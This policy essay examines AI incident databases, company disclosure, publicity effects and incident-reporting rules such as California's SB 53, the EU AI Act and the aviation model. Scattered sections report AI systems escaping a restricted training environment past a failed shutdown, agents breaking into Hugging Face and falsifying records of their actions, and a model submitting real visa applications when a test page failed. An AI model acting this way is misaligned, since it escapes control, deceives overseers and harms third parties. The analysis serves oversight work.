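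Jiao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 of the incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. They gave each incident a primary "failure mode", the failure most directly implicated in the harm.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Largest failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisation | 779 | Use that violates the norms of the setting (398), breach of rules or governance (227), design that encourages over-reliance or a false impression of humanity (146) |
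| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | Unreliability (128), invented content (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Leaks of private information |

Only 15% of the incidents had a technical failure of the model as the primary cause. In Almendralejo, Spain, for instance, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates, and the app did what they wanted. The girls in the images had never used it, and testing whether the model gives accurate answers would not have helped them. If these proportions are even roughly right, a developer who responds to incidents only by improving the model will miss most of the lessons, many of which are for schools, app stores and regulators.

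The proportions are uncertain, though. Two people coded each incident, and in a sample of 150 their agreement on failure modes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally want 0.80 for firm conclusions and treat 0.67 as about the minimum for tentative ones. The coders had particular trouble telling violations of a setting's norms from breaches of governance rules, the most common and third most common failure modes. That confusion would not change the total of 779, because both belong to the same group. The coders also struggled to separate malicious use from merely improper use.

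Recording only one failure per incident has a larger effect. The study classed the detector that mistook chips for a gun as a technical failure, although Jiao and colleagues say the harm was severe because of the armed response. If the study included contributing failures, nearly every type would probably be more common. The study also counts only reported incidents, and one product can account for many of them. Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, are rarely reported.

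### Invented court citations

Publicity is not enough to stop a failure from recurring. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in which ChatGPT had made up several precedents. The story was reported around the world, yet lawyers have continued to cite cases invented by AI, even though the fault is easy to understand, anyone with access to a legal database can check for it in minutes, and lawyers have strong professional reasons to avoid it.

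Invented material has kept appearing in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who maintains a database of court decisions dealing with such material, had listed more than 500 by the end of 2025. Of the 148 AIID incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026, 19 concerned errors in legal filings and other formal records.

The count can't show whether lawyers have learned, because far more of them now use AI. Nobody has measured how much AI use has grown in legal work, but if it grew 19-fold, as Trout and colleagues' usage index did, the count could have risen tenfold while the share of AI-assisted briefs with invented cases fell by almost half. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become much more alert to invented cases, so a higher proportion of them is reported.

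The people making the mistake are also often different each time. Many are members of the public who represent themselves and have never read a legal newsletter. Lawyers who have been fined may well have learned a lasting lesson, even if new people make the same mistake each year. To separate these effects, a researcher could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year, then measure how often lawyers or firms with one case on record had a second. The sample would include errors that nobody had noticed, and the repeat rate would distinguish learning from one's own failures from learning from others'.

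The record shows that a famous example of a failure isn't enough to eliminate it. A firm that has software or a junior lawyer check every citation before filing doesn't need its staff to remember the New York case.

### Incidents that changed a test, a safeguard or a rule

Some AI incidents have led to specific changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users. The company acknowledged that none of its pre-launch tests had tracked flattery and said it would add some. There is strong evidence that the incident prompted this change, because OpenAI gave it as the reason and the change addressed the exact gap. This doesn't show that the new tests made later models flatter people less, since OpenAI also changed how it trained them.

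In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would keep them still after a collision of that kind. Here too the incident clearly led to the repair, but the software's effect on safety was never properly tested, because Cruise had suspended its driverless service and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business.

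An improvement around the time of an incident may have other causes. In the figures that Mengesha and colleagues used, the rate at which OpenAI's models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide fell from about 60% to 20% at the start of August 2025, when a new model came out. The parents of a teenager who had died sued the company on 26 August. Their lawsuit may have contributed to the later fall to 8%, but it can't explain the first and larger one. Earlier cases might, and so might ordinary improvement in the models.

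Some judges also introduced new rules after the invented cases in New York were discovered. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, did so within weeks, before the New York court had fined the lawyers. He began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Other judges adopted their own versions, though many did not adopt any.

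That unevenness could provide better causal evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, studied a similar case in medicine. In 2019 the FDA ended a reporting exemption for certain types of medical device and released 6 million previously withheld adverse event reports. Cunningham and Kao compared the change in innovation in the affected markets with the change elsewhere, to cancel out anything that affected the whole industry. Innovation in the affected markets fell by 19%, which could mean that firms sensibly abandoned risky designs or that patients lost useful ones. For AI, a researcher could measure the change in invented citations per thousand filings in courts that introduced a certification rule, and compare it with the change over the same period in courts that did not.

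## Does publishing incidents make companies change?

A company may fix a failure because its engineers learned from it, or because other people found out about it. Once an incident is public, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares and victims can sue. Regulators can open inquiries, insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and staff can object or resign.

To act on a public incident record, customers need the company's name and another product to switch to. Insurers need to know the size of past losses and how much the product was used, but the AIID's standard fields include neither. An earlier entry about the same product can help a plaintiff prove that a danger was foreseeable.

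Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that if businesses had to disclose incidents, the developers who supply those businesses would also try harder to prevent problems.

### Who responds to an AI incident

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka studied what companies and others do after an incident. They downloaded the AIID's 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on 10 March 2025. They took each incident's developer and deployer from the database's fields, and sorted the people harmed into eight overlapping groups, such as users, employees and members of the public who could not have avoided the system. In 48 of the incidents, editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", and the researchers read all 638 reports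 on those incidents.

The tag was meant for official public statements by a developer or deployer. Only five of the 163 reports with the tag fitted that definition. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a report from the maker of a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

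Other tagged reports quoted companies answering journalists or regulators, and these companies often blamed someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a company's sepsis-prediction software made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, the company pointed out that customers could adjust the software.

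One might expect more responses when everyone knows who is responsible, but the researchers found the opposite:

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation both developed and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 4% of incidents in the first row had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. But the tagged responses in the second row came from victims, parents and politicians, because there was no known company to respond. Four-fifths of the incidents in that row involved deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, for example, students reportedly circulated fake nude images of girls at their high school. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington.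 The state promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The proposed laws almost entirely targeted whoever makes or shares such images, and there was little discussion of the social media companies that let people post them anonymously.

Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. In seven incidents with a tagged response, a company had harmed users of a system it had both developed and deployed. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, partly under existing trading and data laws. In most of the others, the company only issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. But when Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. The researchers suggest that organisations have more leverage than individual users, but they call the evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases.

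Richards, Benn and Zilka conclude that the AIID is more useful for studying responsibility than for studying technical causes. News stories rarely explain what went wrong inside a system, but they report who complained, who apologised, who sued and whether a law changed. This is a good use of the data, but a company that quietly repairs a fault leaves no response for editors to tag, and editors can miss a public statement. The figure of five is therefore a minimum, and even a full list of statements would not show which companies had changed their products.

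### What companies tell investors

Investors have more leverage than most users, and companies listed on American stock exchanges must report to them regularly. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether incidents in the AIID appear in those reports. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of them. For each incident, they searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of significant events that the company filed in the following 12 months.

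| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as an investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general warnings were often only loosely relevant. Just 84 of the 278 covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in the incident.

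Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million from winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors accounted for two of the four specific disclosures and reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise. The fourth concerned a lawsuit against Meta. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation and other harmful content, or the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure or a report of a legal consequence.

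The main result seems solid. Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents where they had found no specific disclosure, and they found nothing they had missed. A second coder disagreed about all three cases in the "legal consequence" row, but moving them would barely change the overall result. The study doesn't cover earnings calls, company websites, or privately held companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

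The low rate does not show that companies broke the law. American securities law treats a fact as "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, this depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, an expected loss of $5 million. That would probably be material to a company that earns $20 million a year, but probably not to Alphabet. A small loss can still be material if it reveals a flaw in a company's main product, but a wrongful arrest or even a death can be immaterial to a large company's investors.

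A company also does not have to announce every material fact as soon as it learns of it. It must do so if a specific rule requires it, or if silence would make something else it has said misleading. One such rule covers material cybersecurity incidents, but no equivalent existed for AI during the study. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these filings, define material AI incidents, with examples including systematic model failures and major outages.

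Companies discuss AI more in their filings, but this hasn't had the effect that such a rule might. By 2024, companies in every S&P 500 industry mentioned AI in their annual reports, increasingly as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026). Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies had become more likely to disclose actual incidents. Investors can read about incidents in the news, but filings add little pressure if they mention an incident only after it has become expensive.

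### What naming companies has achieved

Better evidence that publicity changes products comes from an audit of face-analysis software. In 2018, *Gender Shades* tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender from photographs. It named the companies and published their error rates, which were highest for darker-skinned women. All three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

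The second audit also tested two companies that the first had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, and both companies did significantly worse overall than the three named ones. This is consistent with companies improving because they were named. But the first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving at the same speed from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, and may have improved more on that test than in everyday use. The products tested are now long out of date.

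The best causal evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when a workplace's fines exceeded a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace fined slightly more than the threshold is probably much like one fined slightly less, but only the first gets a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared workplaces on either side of the threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a dangerous workplace.

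After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about 5 km. The effect was smaller further away but detectable up to 50 km. Injuries also fell. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, compares this with earlier findings that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Inspectors counted the violations, so employers could not have produced the fall in violations by keeping fewer records.

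Publicity worked through people who could put pressure on an employer. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, and Johnson concludes that employers were mostly trying to avoid costly reactions from workers. Customers may have played a part too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

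An entry in an AI incident database is probably less effective at changing a company's behaviour than an OSHA press release. OSHA publicised violations its own inspectors had found and fined, while the AIID mostly records allegations. OSHA's releases also reached the workers at risk, whereas the people harmed by AI rarely work for the developer, and many have no practical way to avoid the system. The 73% improvement is therefore evidence of what publicity can do when an official finding reaches people who can put pressure on the company, and it would be unwise to expect the same from a database entry.

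### The reactions of 2026

On Friday 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Legislators and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, so publicity may have forced the pause, but the sequence of events does not prove it.

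OpenAI itself linked the pause to a different cause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 20 September, five days before the disclosure, a research model found a gap in the filtering of its restricted training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI also stopped evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models, and said it would resume work after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing.

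A failed shutdown is a good reason to stop training whether or not anyone outside knows about it. The five-day gap could mean that OpenAI made a purely technical decision that took a few days, or that it acted only when it was about to face bad publicity. Records of when its managers decided on the pause, and what they discussed, could help show which explanation is right. OpenAI had also paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face attack, but the reason for that pause is similarly hard to determine because the attack and the publicity came so close together.

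The order of events is clearer for the false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". But Anthropic had announced its cut in internet access in the same report that disclosed the tip, so the public criticism can't have caused that change. The expectation of criticism might have, because a company that knows it will publish an incident has a reason to prepare a remedy first. Comparing events before and after publication would miss that effect.

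The clearest sign that year that publication changed a company's behaviour was Anthropic's response to OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI admitted in July to the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic ran the search that found its own three break-ins. Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's admission. It was looking for the same kind of event OpenAI had just disclosed, and the timing is hard to explain unless that disclosure prompted the search. The first change was that Anthropic looked harder for incidents, which does not establish whether its models became safer as a result.

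Legal consequences take longer. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit may eventually force changes, but it is too recent to have done so. It is also a reaction to the attack, not only to OpenAI's reports about it. OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in first.

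### How publicity can backfire

The police did not know that an AI model had sent the tip, so Anthropic could have avoided the criticism from Philadelphia by not searching its old transcripts. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and about ten more to report it. Criticism of the ten days encourages companies to report faster, but criticism of the 72 days could discourage them from searching old transcripts at all.

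Comparing companies by the incidents they publish can discourage careful monitoring. Suppose two companies each have 100 episodes of misbehaviour in a million test runs. One has monitors that catch 80 of them, and the other has monitors that catch 10. If both publish everything they find, the more careful company looks eight times worse. Even if it then halves its true rate of misbehaviour, it will report 40 episodes and still look four times worse than its rival. The easiest way for it to improve its reputation would be to monitor less or to log fewer episodes as incidents.

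Ranking companies by raw incident count also puts larger companies at a disadvantage, and a company could move down the ranking just by losing customers. In Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, Alphabet, whose products have billions of users, had 86 incidents, while SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detector for police forces, had four.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a related objection to mandatory reporting in the Bloomberg Government article. He warns that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies, produce little useful information and expose those that report to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replies that reporting reduces the legal risk, because a company that has studied other firms' incidents and acted on them can show a court that it behaved reasonably. Both could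 be right, depending on whether a company's records show that it made repairs promptly or ignored warnings. Records of ignored warnings help the plaintiff unless a safe harbour limits how courts can use them.

McGregor argues that the lack of good public statistics hurts responsible companies, because without them people blame the whole industry for the harm its least responsible member does. McGregor points out that passengers trust airlines partly because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. Waymo's record supports this argument. When another company's robotaxi injures someone, Waymo can cite its own injury rate per million miles, which an insurer or a city can check against legally required crash reports.

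This answers the objection about size, but only partly answers the one about detection. A robotaxi company can hardly overlook a crash that puts someone in hospital, but a developer with poor monitors can honestly report a low rate of misbehaviour by its agents. Public statistics are therefore most likely to protect careful companies when the harms covered are hard to miss. Jeanmarie would make reporting mandatory only for events such as deaths and disruptions of critical infrastructure, and keep it voluntary for near misses. Thierer also favours a focus on critical incidents, so the two agree more about what companies should have to report than about whether reporting will lead to lawsuits.

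## Can one reporting system serve both learning and accountability?

Suppose the maker of an AI scribe finds that an update in March made its software add false reports of drug use to one in 5,000 notes. An engineer there noticed the problem in April, and the company fixed it in June. A report with those facts would help other makers test their scribes for the same fault. It would also help a patient whose false note dates from May to build a case against the company, because it shows that the company kept selling the software after an employee knew about the problem. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the more a report explains about what failed and who knew, the more it helps anyone building such a case.

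People who could report incidents know this. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also warn that firms expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report. But the patient in the example has a fair claim, which would fail if the system hid all the evidence.

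### How aviation keeps the two apart

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a confidential reporting system in 1975 to pass on warnings of this kind. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, soon took over collecting the reports. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot and send back the part of the form with the pilot's name,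 stamped with the date.

The stamped slip matters if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar data. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, and it does not apply if the FAA has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

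After a crash, the NTSB investigates and states the probable cause. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154) bars the use of any part of the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. Courts can admit the investigators' factual reports, which the board's regulations distinguish from its own report. A victim's family can therefore use the facts the investigators gathered but has to find its own experts to argue about the cause. A manufacturer can help the investigators knowing that the board's conclusion won't be evidence in such a suit.

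NASA's system protects individuals, whereas most reports about advanced AI would come from companies. A separate FAA programme may be a closer model. Under it, an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it promptly discloses its own inadvertent violation, stops it and agrees on a lasting fix.

Wei and Heim call the NASA system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, but doubt that the AI industry could simply copy it. The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy it, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. AI developers compete harder than airlines over technical secrets. Unions also help to run several of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and AI developers have almost none.

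Anonymity would also be much harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most people in the industry could identify the developer from a report that a thousand agents had organised themselves through a hidden message board, even with every name removed.

### The choices that follow from the goal

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The most important is the system's goal, and five of the others tend to depend on whether that goal is learning or accountability.

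| Choice | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff or companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies or the public, to a regulator |
| How far the danger got | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Often confidential | Usually known when the reporter is a company |
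| What happens next | Analysis and shared warnings | Audits, penalties or orders to change |

The seventh choice is which type of incident to cover. Most of the systems studied handle either safety incidents or violations of people's rights, but not both. AI can cause either, and sometimes both in the same event.

Few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because incentives that serve one tend to undermine the other. For example, someone who expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer a report. Wei and Heim therefore suggest building several systems, each with a single goal. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff.

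Mandatory reporting can change behaviour as well as inform regulators. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that make companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints, so the wording of a threshold can matter. Carmakers have also exploited vague wording, and one told regulators that a problem was unrelated to safety, then recalled cars for it.

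Mandatory reporting usually covers only serious harm, which leaves out most of the events that engineers could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

### The rules as they stand

Most new AI reporting rules are mandatory and cover serious harm. The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

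In the United States, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
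- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version would have tied reporting to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

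The federal government has issued only voluntary guidance. NIST (the national standards agency), NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

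| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | Not covered | No duty to publish reports |
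| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not covered | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Only some cases of deception | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
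| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | The same as in California | Yearly reports by the office |
| US federal guidance | A control incident or near miss | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | Covered | Encouraged |

The 72-hour deadline comes from the trade news site The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay would include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 would cover very little until those rules apply.

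The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay": two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

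### Would the rules have caught the 2026 incidents?

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an obvious test case. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold.

The text of the law makes this understandable. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might have applied. Some agents had falsified records of what they had done, and although this happened during a test, the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke deception. The clause would then apply only if the episode showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra would probably disagree about that with the people at OpenAI who saw the episode as a one-off. A reporting duty that depends on such a disputed judgement gives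 a company plenty of room to decide it has nothing to report.

New York's law would probably give the same result because it uses the same definition. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, says the state should have adopted it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

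OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that does not prove it was obliged to, since a company may report a doubtful case as a precaution. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules require neither an independent investigation of an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The federal definition of a control incident clearly fits the break-in, and it also fits another case that Hoefer describes. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. No state law would require Anthropic to report this, but another developer could learn from it that an agent may turn to a live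 page when a test page fails.

The federal definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page for an agent to read. That makes sense for studying agents that go beyond their instructions unprompted, but investigators often can't tell at first whether an attacker was involved.

Reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. OpenAI went public two days after it found evidence that its agents were responsible, which would have met even a 72-hour deadline. The long delay came before the discovery, as it did with Anthropic's false murder tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not press a company to look for incidents.

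### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover both the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, including near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons across the industry.

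GovAI also recommends that regulators specify which data developers must keep, because investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from logs the company has deleted. It also recommends a more reliable way to trace an agent to whoever runs it, since it is hard to report an incident to the responsible developer without knowing who that is. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed an attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

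These changes still focus on frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law misses much of the risk because it identifies models by the money and computing power used to train them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

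If a small accounting firm builds an agent from a downloaded open model and the agent deletes a client's records, SB 53 doesn't require the firm or the model's developer to report it. The firm is not a frontier developer, and the model's developer can't see what happened on the firm's computers. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to all the companies that adapt and deploy a model, and would judge risk by how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it can use and where it works. They also want to make reports easier to file, set standards for declaring conflicts of interest, and develop methods for investigating models whose training may reward them for misleading investigators.

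Pesticide reporting is a precedent for collecting information along a whole supply chain. Pesticides can harm farm workers, neighbours and shoppers, so farms, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute information. AI resembles pesticides more than aviation in this respect.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the broadest proposal. It recommends three reporting channels under one national framework. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people and organisations without that duty could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate channel. Reports would use a standard set of fields so that they could be compared, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. Dixon and Frase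 found that because healthcare relied on voluntary reports, many incidents went unreported and analysts could not combine the data.

The patient with the false drug history would benefit most from the public channel. Such a case may not involve a frontier developer, and the harm may be too small to require a report. A public channel would still need publicity and simple forms. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency.

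### Burden, secrecy and immunity

Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting adds work for the authorities as well as for companies, particularly if people have to review every report. Suppose developers filed 30,000 episodes a year, in line with the tens of thousands that Mills reported for Axios, and an official spent half an hour on each. Reading them would take 15,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. A government could afford that, but not a full investigation of each episode. It could ask for a narrative only in serious cases and for monthly totals of the rest. Overlapping rules also create avoidable work. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

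Legal risk is a harder problem because it can make silence the rational choice. Suppose reporting a near miss adds $2 million to a company's expected legal costs, while staying quiet would cost it $10 million if the story came out. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of the story coming out is above 20%. That chance is probably lower for a near miss inside a company's own test environment.

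A government could lower that threshold to 5% by quadrupling the cost of silence to $40 million, or by cutting the cost of reporting to $500,000. Harsher penalties for silence could, like bad publicity, discourage a company from looking for incidents. A safe harbour, which limits how far anyone can use a report against the company that filed it, does not have this drawback. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours in pilot schemes. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they participated in good faith.

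Immunity could shield negligence. A company might know that its test environment leaks, report every escape and repair nothing. If the safe harbour covered everything in its reports, reporting would protect the company from the consequences of not fixing the leaks.

Limits like those in aviation would address most of this objection. A safe harbour for AI could exclude deliberate violations and incidents that injured someone, and lapse if the company failed to carry out its own repair plan. It could also follow the NTSB rule by keeping an investigation's conclusions out of court while leaving the logs available as evidence. In the scribe example, the patient's lawyers could still obtain the engineer's message from April, but not the company's later analysis of why nobody acted on it. Companies would probably find this less attractive than full immunity, and the railway programme suggests that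 some would stay out. The most serious incidents therefore need a mandatory reporting rule, with or without a voluntary scheme.

Reports can also help attackers. Someone who reads how an agent escaped from a sandbox learns which weakness to use. Software companies handle a similar risk by keeping a flaw secret until they have fixed it. Wei and Heim point out that this works less well for AI safety failures, which occur only some of the time and are hard for developers to patch in the model. If developers had to wait for a complete fix, they might never publish. Sharing a full report with other developers and a shorter one with the public would be more practical.

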